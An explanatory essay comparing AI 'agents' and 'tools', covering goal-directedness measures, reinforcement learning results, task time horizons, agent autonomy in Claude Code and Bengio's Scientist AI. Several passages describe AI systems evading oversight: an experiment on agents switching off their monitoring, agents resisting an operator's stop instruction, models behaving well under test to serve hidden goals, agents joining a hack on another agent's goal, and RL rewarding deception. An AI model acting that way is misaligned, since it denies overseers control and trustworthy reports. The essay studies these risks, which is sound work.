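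Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving through a grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent models fitted about 900 times better than the device models. When it ran in circles, the device models fitted much better. In another run, it headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Agent models that allowed a change of goal fitted this far better than the device models, but agent models with a fixed goal fitted it far worse. A system that often changes its goals may therefore look like a device to an observer who expects goals to last.

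Their method can also give shorter descriptions more weight. They put a thermostat on a "knife edge" because the mechanical description, "if the room is cold, start heating", is about as short as the agent description, "keep the room near the chosen temperature". AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose a move without searching ahead, is much more clearly an agent. A mechanical description would have to list its enormous number of weights, while describing it as an agent only requires saying that it wants to win at Go. By this test, a system can count as an agent even if it only reacts to its input, so a sceptic can't rule out agency in a language model just by pointing out that it picks one token after another.

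### Whether the system would have adapted

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as, roughly, systems that would behave differently if their actions had different effects. This excludes a rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly and block the water, because the rock would not change if the pipe were wider. An observer who looked only at the result might conclude that the rock was trying to block the pipe.

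Their example is a mouse on ice that can go left or right. It reaches the side it chose 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and going left gets it with probability 30%. If the ice became so slippery that the mouse slipped to the wrong side 75% of the time, those figures would swap. The mouse would be an agent if it started going left after a chance to learn this, but not if it kept going right.

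The same idea applies to the warehouse robot. If someone moves the charger and the robot goes to the new location once it has had time to detect the change, then the match between its earlier path and the painted line was a coincidence.

Kenton and colleagues don't count a thermostat alone as an agent, because it doesn't adapt when its actions have different effects. If an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends and the weights stop changing, the system alone usually can't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different system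 in a different environment.

Language models are a harder case because they can adapt by reading. If a coding agent's usual command stops working and the agent reads the reason in an error message, it can try another command without any change to its weights. It therefore passes the test in situations where an older game-playing system would need retraining.

### Scoring how goal-directed a system is

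MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score. It measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. For a choice among *n* options,

score = average of [ln *q*(choice) − ln(1/*n*)]

where *q* is the probability that the goal model gave to the option the system chose. The goal model can have any level of competence, from perfect to useless, and is as random as that level allows. The observer uses whichever level predicts best.

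Suppose a mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also gives that move a probability of 80%, so the score is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any system that can't affect whether it gets the cheese. Scores add up over a series of choices, so a longer task allows a higher total.

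A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally unlikely to be an accident. Easy goals give low scores. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, the best possible strategy scored lower for reaching it, because many other strategies would have reached it too.

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer considers. Any fully predictable system, like Shah's twitching robot, gets the maximum score for producing exactly the actions it produces. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in scoring a language model on its own text. An observer should score it on something the text affects, such as what a reader goes on to believe.

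They also prove a result about intermediate steps. If a system can affect next week only through the state of things tomorrow, it will score at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's. Nobody therefore has to wait a week for evidence, but a high score for an early step doesn't show what the step is for. A coding agent that makes tonight's tests pass would score the same whether it was finishing the job or building trust that it planned to abuse.

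### Grading several properties separately

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give each system a profile of four grades from 0 to 5, rather than one score. Autonomy is how much the system does without direction or oversight. Efficacy depends on how much it can change its surroundings and on whether those surroundings are simulated, physical, or reachable only through people. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing one simple goal to generating new ones, and generality is the range of tasks the system can do.

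A Waymo self-driving car scores 4 on everything except generality, where it scores 2. Its total is higher than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which scores 3 on everything except goal complexity, where it scores 4. Yet hardly anyone worries that self-driving cars will take over the world. A regulator concerned about crashes should look at the car's efficacy, but one concerned about loss of control needs a different measure.

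The efficacy scale supports one of Yudkowsky's points about tools. A system that acts only through people can score as high as 4 if its influence over them is comprehensive, the same score as a machine with an intermediate effect on the physical world. The grades also apply to a product in use rather than to a model, so adding tools raises efficacy and adding memory raises goal complexity even if the underlying model stays the same.

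### Five systems under five tests

In the table, the route planner only displays routes, the chatbot answers one question, and the coding agent works overnight without approval. The profiles list autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, in that order. The verdicts on the thermostat for prediction, model comparison and adaptation, and on the chess engine for prediction, come from the works that proposed those tests. The last three profiles are based on those of AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, but the coding agent gets one extra point for autonomy. The other entries are estimates.

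| System | Does goal talk help prediction? | Agent or device model? | Would it adapt? | Goal-directedness score | Profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | About even | No | High for room temperature | 1, 3, 1, 1 |
| Route planner | A little | Probably agent | No | High for drivers' travel time | 1, 2, 1, 1 |
| Chess engine | Yes | Agent | Only if someone updates its rules | High for winning | 3, 1, 2, 1 |
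| Chatbot | Partly | Depends on the goals considered | Sometimes, if the prompt describes the change | Unknown for effects on the reader | 2, 2, 3, 3 |
| Coding agent | Yes | Agent | Yes, during the task | High for passing tests | 4, 3, 4, 3 |

The route planner is the most useful case of disagreement. Its routes shorten journeys, so it scores high for drivers' travel time. But it fails the adaptation test, because it would display the same route even if every driver did the opposite of what it recommended. A planner that changed its display to exploit drivers' reactions would pass. The adaptation test therefore separates Karnofsky's tool from Yudkowsky's disease-curing tool, which chose its words for their effect on the patient.

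The chess engine is an agent by most of these tests but has almost no effect outside its game. The coding agent looks like an agent in every column, but those results apply only to one night's work.

### Acting unaided and having lasting goals

Suppose the coding agent fixes most of the bugs on a list overnight, then stops. The next night, a fresh copy of the same model works on an unrelated program for another company. Both copies are agents in the commercial sense. But if the model doesn't pursue the same outcome on both nights, it is closer to a tool for the purposes of the standard argument, because it has no reason to prevent anyone from switching it off between jobs. By contrast, an oracle might need approval for every action and still promote the same goal in thousands of conversations.

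Sales of AI agents are good evidence for Gwern's prediction that AI systems will act on their own, but they don't refute Drexler, who doubts that such systems need goals that last beyond the task they are given.

The two properties become harder to separate as tasks get longer. A goal that lasts only as long as the job is reassuring if the job takes a night, but much less so if it takes three years and involves running a company. Soares's argument about long tasks is strongest in cases like the second.

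"Goals of its own" is ambiguous too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the hundreds of AI agents that adopted the goal of hacking the site got it from another AI agent, not from a human. In that sense the goal was their own, but that doesn't mean they had it beforehand or would have kept it for their next task. Still, a short-lived goal from another machine was enough to cause a serious incident, so not every kind of harm requires lasting goals.

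To look for a lasting goal, a researcher could apply the goal-directedness score to many unrelated tasks together. For example, an experiment could have 200 tasks in which the agent can switch its monitoring on or off without affecting the task. Monitoring would start on in half of them and off in the other half. An agent that ignored the switch would finish with monitoring off in half the tasks and score 0. An agent that finished with monitoring off in 80% of the tasks, whether it started on or off, would score 0.19 per task, the same as the mouse. The second result would be much better evidence for the risk argument than any amount of skill at correcting software.

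### Measures from 2026

Chiappetta and Mahari's *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) comes closest to grading lasting goals directly. Their Functional Intentionality Test covers purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, all of which courts and philosophers have used to infer what people intend. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a purely reactive system scores 0 for purpose, and one that can restate its goal but is easily redirected scores 1. A score of 4 requires self-directed agency that continues across contexts.

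Part of the purpose grade depends on how well a system resists hostile attempts to redirect it. This resistance helps when a coding agent finds a stranger's instructions hidden on a web page, but it would be bad if the agent also resisted its operator's instruction to stop. A developer would need to measure the two separately. Chiappetta and Mahari also argue that design choices, such as how much memory a system has and how far ahead it plans, affect how purposeful it is. If so, developers can partly control how purposeful their systems are, as Drexler hopes.

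*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) grades how a system manages context, interaction history and different kinds of input, how it revises its plans within a session, and what it knows about its own state. A low profile is meant to indicate that the intentional stance will predict the system's behaviour poorly. *Math for AI safety* treats the definition of agency as an open problem and suggests the time horizon as a proxy, meaning the highest task difficulty at which a system succeeds about half the time. This is easier to measure than a goal, but a system could complete very long tasks without having any goals that outlast them.

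Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model's internals as well as its behaviour in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to find its way through mazes drawn in text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

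It seems more likely that the model had learned from text about games that keys are worth collecting than that it wanted keys, but the runs alone don't settle this. Arghal and colleagues then trained small programs, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of where the model and the goal were, along with plans several moves long, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. This is promising for finding goals that behaviour doesn't reveal, but the experimenters already knew which goal to look for because they had assigned it.

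### Whether the observer decides the answer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the same behaviour may fit several goals. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Rajcic and Søgaard add that calculations for one mouse become much harder with two, because each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. This is a practical problem for anyone who wants to score hundreds of AI agents working together.

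*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends the objection from goals to the system itself. An observer has to choose where the system ends and its environment begins, and which causes to include. This choice matters for the thermostat, which fails the adaptation test alone but passes it together with its designers. Gwern's point about Google Maps also depends on treating the company's tests and the drivers as part of the system.

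The best answer goes back to Dennett, who wrote that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about its success or failure are "perfectly objective". Once two observers agree on the system, the situation and the candidate goals, they can calculate the same score. If two goals explain the past equally well, the observers can set up a case where the goals would lead to different behaviour. To find out whether a mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, they can replace it with another. To find out whether a coding agent wants its tests to pass or its program to work, they can give it a faulty test that a working program would fail.

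This approach doesn't produce a single true description of what a system wants, and Dennett accepted that two descriptions might sometimes work equally well. People who worry about AI need to know whether a system will resist correction, which doesn't require a single true description. An experiment can favour one answer even if philosophers never agree on what a goal is.

The answer works less well for goals that nobody has thought of. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a system may score low only because the observer left out the outcome it was pursuing. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with misaligned goals might behave well in a test if doing so served those goals. A low score for resisting correction would therefore be only weak evidence that a system is safe, although a high score would be a strong reason for concern.

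## Second point of difference: whether agents outperform and displace tools

The competition argument concerns only whether an AI acts without a person approving each step, so checking it doesn't require a test for lasting goals. Gwern predicted that AIs that do would be more capable than tools, and that people would prefer them even if they weren't. A good deal of evidence is now available on both claims, and it supports the second much better than the first.

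### What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

Gwern's claim about capability depends on the idea that a system learns more from its own attempts than from text it had no part in choosing. Reinforcement learning on language models tests this fairly directly, because researchers can measure the same model before and after training.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied models trained with rewards for answers a program could check, such as the solution to a maths problem. They used a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of the model's *k* attempts is correct.

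To see why the number of attempts matters, suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 90% on 70 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 30. Pass@1 rises to 63% because the model is much more reliable on the 70 problems, but pass@100 falls to 70% because it can no longer solve the other 30.

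Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. With one attempt per problem, the models trained by reinforcement learning did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the pretrained models overtook them on every maths benchmark tested. On the Minerva benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning when each had 128 attempts per problem.

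A model could reach some correct answers by luck, so the researchers read the reasoning behind them. The pretrained model had produced at least one valid line of reasoning in 24 of 25 cases, even on the hardest school maths problems it could solve. They concluded that this kind of training makes correct reasoning easier to draw out of a model but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did add new kinds.

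If that holds generally, it supports Barak's view that most of a language model's ability comes from predicting text. But the models were fairly small, and most of the experiments used self-contained questions. Yue and colleagues suggested that training on a larger scale, or on tasks where the model interacts with an environment over many turns, might do more.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues the opposite, that reinforcement learning can extend a model's reasoning beyond what the pretrained model could do. A curriculum usually moves from easier problems to harder ones, which could help when the hard problems are almost never solved at first. Suppose a problem has three steps and the pretrained model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so training on that problem alone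 almost never produces a success to reinforce. If training on one-step problems first raises each step to 50%, the model will solve the full problem 12.5% of the time. The pretrained model would have only about a 0.1% chance of solving it even once in 1,000 attempts.

In that example, training has added an ability by any practical standard, although the pretrained model could already do each step. So the two papers may disagree less than their titles suggest, and the answer probably depends on how long developers train the model and what they train it on.

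Reliability is also valuable in itself. A model that is right once in 128 attempts is useful for maths if a program can pick out the correct proof, but an agent with that success rate would send about 127 wrong emails for every right one. Developers therefore have a strong reason to use reinforcement learning even if Yue and colleagues are entirely right. But the benefit isn't specific to agents, since a chatbot that answers correctly the first time is also a better tool.

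### Why a general agent must contain a world model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that a sufficiently general agent must learn to predict the world. Some researchers had hoped that an agent could avoid this difficult task by learning good reactions through trial and error.

Their theorem concerns an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can get from any state to any other and the probabilities never change. The agent receives goals, each of which may be a sequence of up to *n* steps, such as reaching the store room, then the lift, then the roof. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let *P* be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. The theorem says that the agent's choices alone are enough to calculate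 an estimate of *P* whose error is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

If *P* is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for an agent that can handle sequences of 51 steps, and at most 0.05 for one that can handle 201. An agent that is competent at longer tasks must therefore contain a more accurate model. The choices of an agent that only pursues goals it can reach in one step give no information about *P*.

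In the proof, the agent faces choices between two incompatible goals. Imagine a robot that will push a sticking door 100 times and can aim for the door to open either more than *r* times or at most *r* times. A competent robot will pick whichever is more likely. If it switches goals when *r* reaches about 70, its behaviour encodes the fact that the door opens on about 70% of pushes, even if no part of the robot stores that number. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything around them.

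The theorem does not support the converse claim that anything with a good world model is an agent. Richens and colleagues describe planning as using both a world model and a goal to determine what to do. Predicting tomorrow's rain does not make a weather model any more disposed to cause it. The theorem shows that an agent needs the knowledge a good predictor has, but not that agents have better world models than tools do. Since the proof also gives a method for extracting that knowledge, someone could in principle take the world model out of an agent and use it as a tool.

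That tool might still be worse at finding plans. Someone who knows how every chess piece moves has a perfect world model of chess but isn't necessarily a grandmaster. The theorem therefore doesn't settle whether agents outperform tools, but it makes it less surprising that people can quickly turn a strong predictor into an agent, because the predictor already has much of what the agent needs.

### Single prompts and teams of agents

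The most impressive results from something like tool use have come in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company withdrew the three because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

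In Karnofsky's terms, the model was working as a tool. According to the Xena Project, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, so readers of those papers don't have to trust the model. Mathematics is close to the most favorable case for tools, because the answer is the final product and nobody has to act on it.

Other results came from many agents. About 950 copies of Anthropic's Claude searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing system CRISPR. CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research in Copenhagen on the same finding and suspects that people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number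 theory. Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) credits a team of AI agents guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano.

These cases don't show which method is better, since nobody has reported running the same problem both ways, but they do suggest that the answer depends on the task. A search through huge databases divides easily among hundreds of agents, each deciding where to look next, while a proof may need one long line of thought. Even a model given a single prompt may compute for hours before it replies, choosing what to try at every point.

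The manuscripts are also doubtful evidence against Gwern's learning argument. People used the model as a tool, but OpenAI may well have trained it by reinforcement learning, which Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits with driving gains in mathematics and coding generally. Gwern counts choices made in such training as actions. So the manuscripts are good evidence that a very capable system needn't act in the outside world, but no evidence that it could have become so capable by passively reading text. Training also matters for a tool's safety, since reinforcement learning might leave a system with goals even if its owners only ask it questions.

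### How long a task agents can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to finish it, however long the AI takes. METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures to estimate its 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time.

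GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but it didn't have an even chance of success on every task near that length. It always succeeded on roughly a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In January 2026, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year and gave it a one in five chance of passing about 40. In March, she reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

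METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

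The trend in time horizons is more trustworthy than any one figure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. However, a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 40-hour horizon between 17 and 92 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, also found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

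Figures from inside the companies are far lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data with an extrapolation on METR's scale, which gave September's best models a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. That was 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which was therefore about 12 minutes.

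The kind of task explains part of this gap. METR's original tasks are self-contained and a program can score the results, while real work depends on context that nobody has written down. Some requests inside a company may also be impossible. But the gap matters for the competition argument, because a company can drop human checks only if the agent is reliable. If an agent does five jobs in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, and nobody checks in between, it will get all five right only about 33% of the time.

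Agents are also weaker where nobody can quickly check an answer. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard for an employee. This fits the learning argument, since reinforcement learning works best with fast and clear feedback. It also means people can still contribute to much of the work, whereas in chess they no longer could once programs became strong enough.

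### How much freedom users give their agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a good place to look for displacement because it originally asked users to approve every action unless they chose otherwise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, while those with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time.

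Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble instead. In Karnofsky's terms, they had turned a tool into an agent, but they still supervised it.

Most turns were short, with a median of about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand lasted over 45 minutes in January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. The increase was smooth, even when new models came out, so Anthropic concluded that models could already handle more freedom than users gave them. This is some evidence against the simplest version of Gwern's prediction. It suggests that people don't hand over control as soon as a model is capable enough, because trust takes longer to build.

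Anthropic also examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. But human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, probably in part because approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many. These numbers are rough because Claude classified the actions and Anthropic couldn't see whether a customer reviewed the work later.

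Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) then announced in August that an automated check would, by default, replace the user's approval on most plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When it blocks one, Claude looks for another route. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the same default to most of its Claude apps.

This is the clearest case of an agent displacing a tool, and it happened without any new invention. Gwern expected speed to be the reason, and Anthropic mentions longer autonomous work. Anthropic also says that the check caught more dangerous commands in its tests than manual review did, though it sells the agent and so has an interest in the result. If so, the person had become a worse safeguard than the software, at least against that kind of error. People who approve hundreds of harmless commands a day probably stop reading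 them. But a user can also notice problems that the check may miss, such as a safe command that will solve the wrong problem.

For other products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, documented 30 prominent agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They graded each one's autonomy, with higher levels for agents that need less human involvement:

| Kind of agent | Number | Autonomy level |
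|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Agents for business workflows | 13 | 1 to 2 while a customer designs them, 3 to 5 once deployed |

Judging by the business agents, people seem to make their decisions when they set the system up and then leave it to run. But an index of agents doesn't measure how many people still use tools, and this one was completed before Anthropic changed its default.

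Most of the evidence for displacement comes from programming. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent. Anthropic later analysed projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and reported that the share with signs of a coding agent had more than doubled since late 2025. Programmers can run tests to find mistakes and can usually undo them. Hospitals and courts are less able to do either, so the speed of adoption in programming is a poor guide to how quickly they will adopt agents.

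### Where the human bottleneck is

If people slow the work down, better AI should increase the amount of code much more than the amount of finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found this pattern. AI increased coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match.

Amdahl's formula gives a rough estimate of the bottleneck. If coding became 2.8 times faster and the whole process only 1.3 times faster, then about 64% of the original time went to work that AI didn't speed up. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by no more than 56%. The true share could be quite different, because the 2.8 comes from the 180% increase, which is an upper figure and measures activity rather than speed.

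That 64% may include time spent working out what customers want, testing, and waiting for other teams, as well as getting approvals. Removing the approval step would eliminate only the delay that approvals cause. The download figures suggest that progress is also limited by how much new software people want, which agents can't change by acting faster.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, though this may overstate the increase in output, because the order gave developers a reason to split one change into two. The share of pull requests that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is encouraging about quality, but a firm only reverses a change when somebody notices a fault. Still, if the number of changes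 doubles and the number of reviewers doesn't, the firm has to accept delays, review each change less carefully, or, as Gwern would expect, let software do some of the reviewing.

Better AI can also reduce the time the person has to spend. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers had eight hours of their own working time to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Gwern's use of Amdahl's law treats the person's part as fixed, but here it shrank by nearly half with people still in the loop. The pilot covered one task with an easily measured outcome, so the result may not apply to work where the person's main contribution is judgment.

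OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour within the company. It says OpenAI's systems can now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to release a system. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. If it succeeds, people will mostly supervise, and the company will face the choice that Gwern described.

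### Scoring the forecasts

When West asked in 2023 whether anyone could yet evaluate the 2012 forecasts, one commenter thought both sides had been fairly wrong. AI had turned out much more general than Karnofsky's side expected, with single systems useful for many more things. But it was also "extremely non-agentic", and the commenter had expected so much general ability to require agency. The commenter was tempted to call it a draw, but then reread Karnofsky and noticed that his main argument was that AI needn't be an agent, and that this described 2023 well.

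One commenter credited Karnofsky with more or less foreseeing the boom in generative AI, but thought Gwern was already winning because companies were turning these models into agents as fast as they could. Another promised to admit to having been very wrong if, five years later, the best systems were still basically autocomplete and couldn't take long series of actions without people. Agents could take such series of actions on their own well before 2028.

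| Forecast | In 2023 | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: a general AI needn't be an agent | Chatbots supported it | Holds so far, since the same model can work with or without approval |
| Karnofsky: tools should be the default expectation | Looked right | Right about the first products and wrong about the next ones |
| Tallinn: somebody could easily connect a tool to a program that acts | Hobbyists and companies were trying | Right, and now an ordinary product |
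| Gwern: agents would be worth more to customers | Plausible | Right in programming, unclear in most other work |
| Gwern: agents would be more intelligent | Little evidence from language models | Partly right: reinforcement learning helps where answers are easy to check |

The verdict that both sides were partly wrong was fair in 2023 but is now too generous to the tool side. Karnofsky was right about what was technically possible, but he was forecasting what people would build, and Gwern predicted that better. The claim Gwern cared about most, that AI systems need to act in the outside world to improve, is still his weakest. Reinforcement learning has clearly improved these systems, but hardly any of that evidence shows that such action was necessary.

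Some people who expected agents did not expect the kind that has emerged. One commenter in West's thread recalled Soares's 2017 story about how hard it would be to get an AI to fill a cauldron without flooding the room. The commenter thought a robot running on a language model would simply fill it, and stop if asked. Yudkowsky had listed the ability to work out what a user wants among the "magical" parts of Karnofsky's program, but training on text has given both tools and agents much of that ability. Other commenters pointed out that a system can understand an instruction without being reliably disposed to follow it.

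Karnofsky's forecast hasn't been tested yet, because it concerned a vastly superhuman machine, and the best models of late 2026 still can't meet Epoch's standard for an employee. Someone could still build such a machine as a tool, but the companies closest to building one already sell agents and use them to do the research.

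## Third point of difference: whether a capable predictor can be built without goals

Companies sell agents because customers want work done, but that doesn't show that intelligence requires goals. A weather model has no goals, but it is less clear whether the same could be true of a system that can forecast almost anything, including how people will react to its forecasts. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has the most developed design for a general predictor without goals, which he calls Scientist AI. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, he launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

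### The 2025 proposal

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, argue that an AI needs intelligence, goal-directedness, and affordances (ways of acting on the world) to escape human control. A person with locked-in syndrome, who can't move, may be very intelligent but has no affordances. They propose an intelligent system that has no goals and can act only by stating probabilities.

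Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories of cause and effect that could explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over those theories. Suppose a farmer's tomatoes are wilting, and the world model gives a 60% probability to a fungus and 40% to drought. Fungicide would save the plants 90% of the time if the cause is a fungus and 10% of the time if it is drought. The inference machine would calculate the chance that fungicide works as 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58%. A system that used only the most likely theory would answer 90%.

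For each question, the data and the world model determine a single correct probability. If the system always gives that number, it can't choose an answer for its effect on the reader, which is how Yudkowsky's disease-curing tool went wrong. A real neural network will only approximate the correct number, but Bengio and colleagues expect the approximation to improve with more computing power. They therefore expect Scientist AI to become safer as it grows, whereas they think agents become more dangerous.

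They propose three uses: helping scientists, checking the actions of other AI systems, and helping researchers design safer superintelligence. They would adapt an existing model to do the checking in the short term and train a new system from scratch in the long term.

Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) write in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, that if two theories fit the past equally well, the system averages over them and has no drive to find out which is right. A scientist could ask it which experiment would best separate the theories, but it wouldn't look for one unprompted. If Gwern is right that systems learn faster by choosing their own experiments, this system would learn more slowly, because people would have to choose for it.

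### Where unplanned goals come from

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) presents a formal argument about one component of the system, called the Predictor. The paper traces the danger to implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified and that may not be visible in the system's answers.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio, like Drexler, traces this behaviour partly to imitating text written by people with goals, and partly to reinforcement learning, which can reward flattery and deception.

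If he is right, leaving out reinforcement learning wouldn't be enough. A model trained only to predict text could still continue an email from an executive whose project is about to be cancelled, and the continuation would probably be an attempt to save the project. The 2026 design therefore changes both what the system learns from and how it learns.

### One sentence, from web page to answer

Suppose the maker of a fictional pill called Zelvex wrote on its website in March 2024, "Zelvex prevents migraines." A language model trained on that page becomes slightly more likely to produce the sentence. In Bengio's design, software rewrites the sentence before training as "The maker of Zelvex stated on its website in March 2024 that Zelvex prevents migraines." The new sentence is true whether or not the pill works.

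Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualization. It records something as fact only if it is a direct measurement, a proven statement or the output of a computation. Almost everything else, including greetings and opinions such as "Red is the best color", is recorded as something somebody said. If the internet were full of pages claiming that the Earth is flat, the system would learn more about the people who write them but would not necessarily start repeating the claim.

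Another component, the Explainer, then proposes statements that might account for the record. These must include the claim itself, "Zelvex prevents migraines", and could include the statement that the maker would advertise the pill whether or not it worked. The Predictor gives each statement a probability.

To see what the answer should be, suppose that one new migraine pill in ten works. A maker would claim success 95% of the time if its pill worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Zelvex works, given the claim, is

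0.1 × 0.95 / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 15%.

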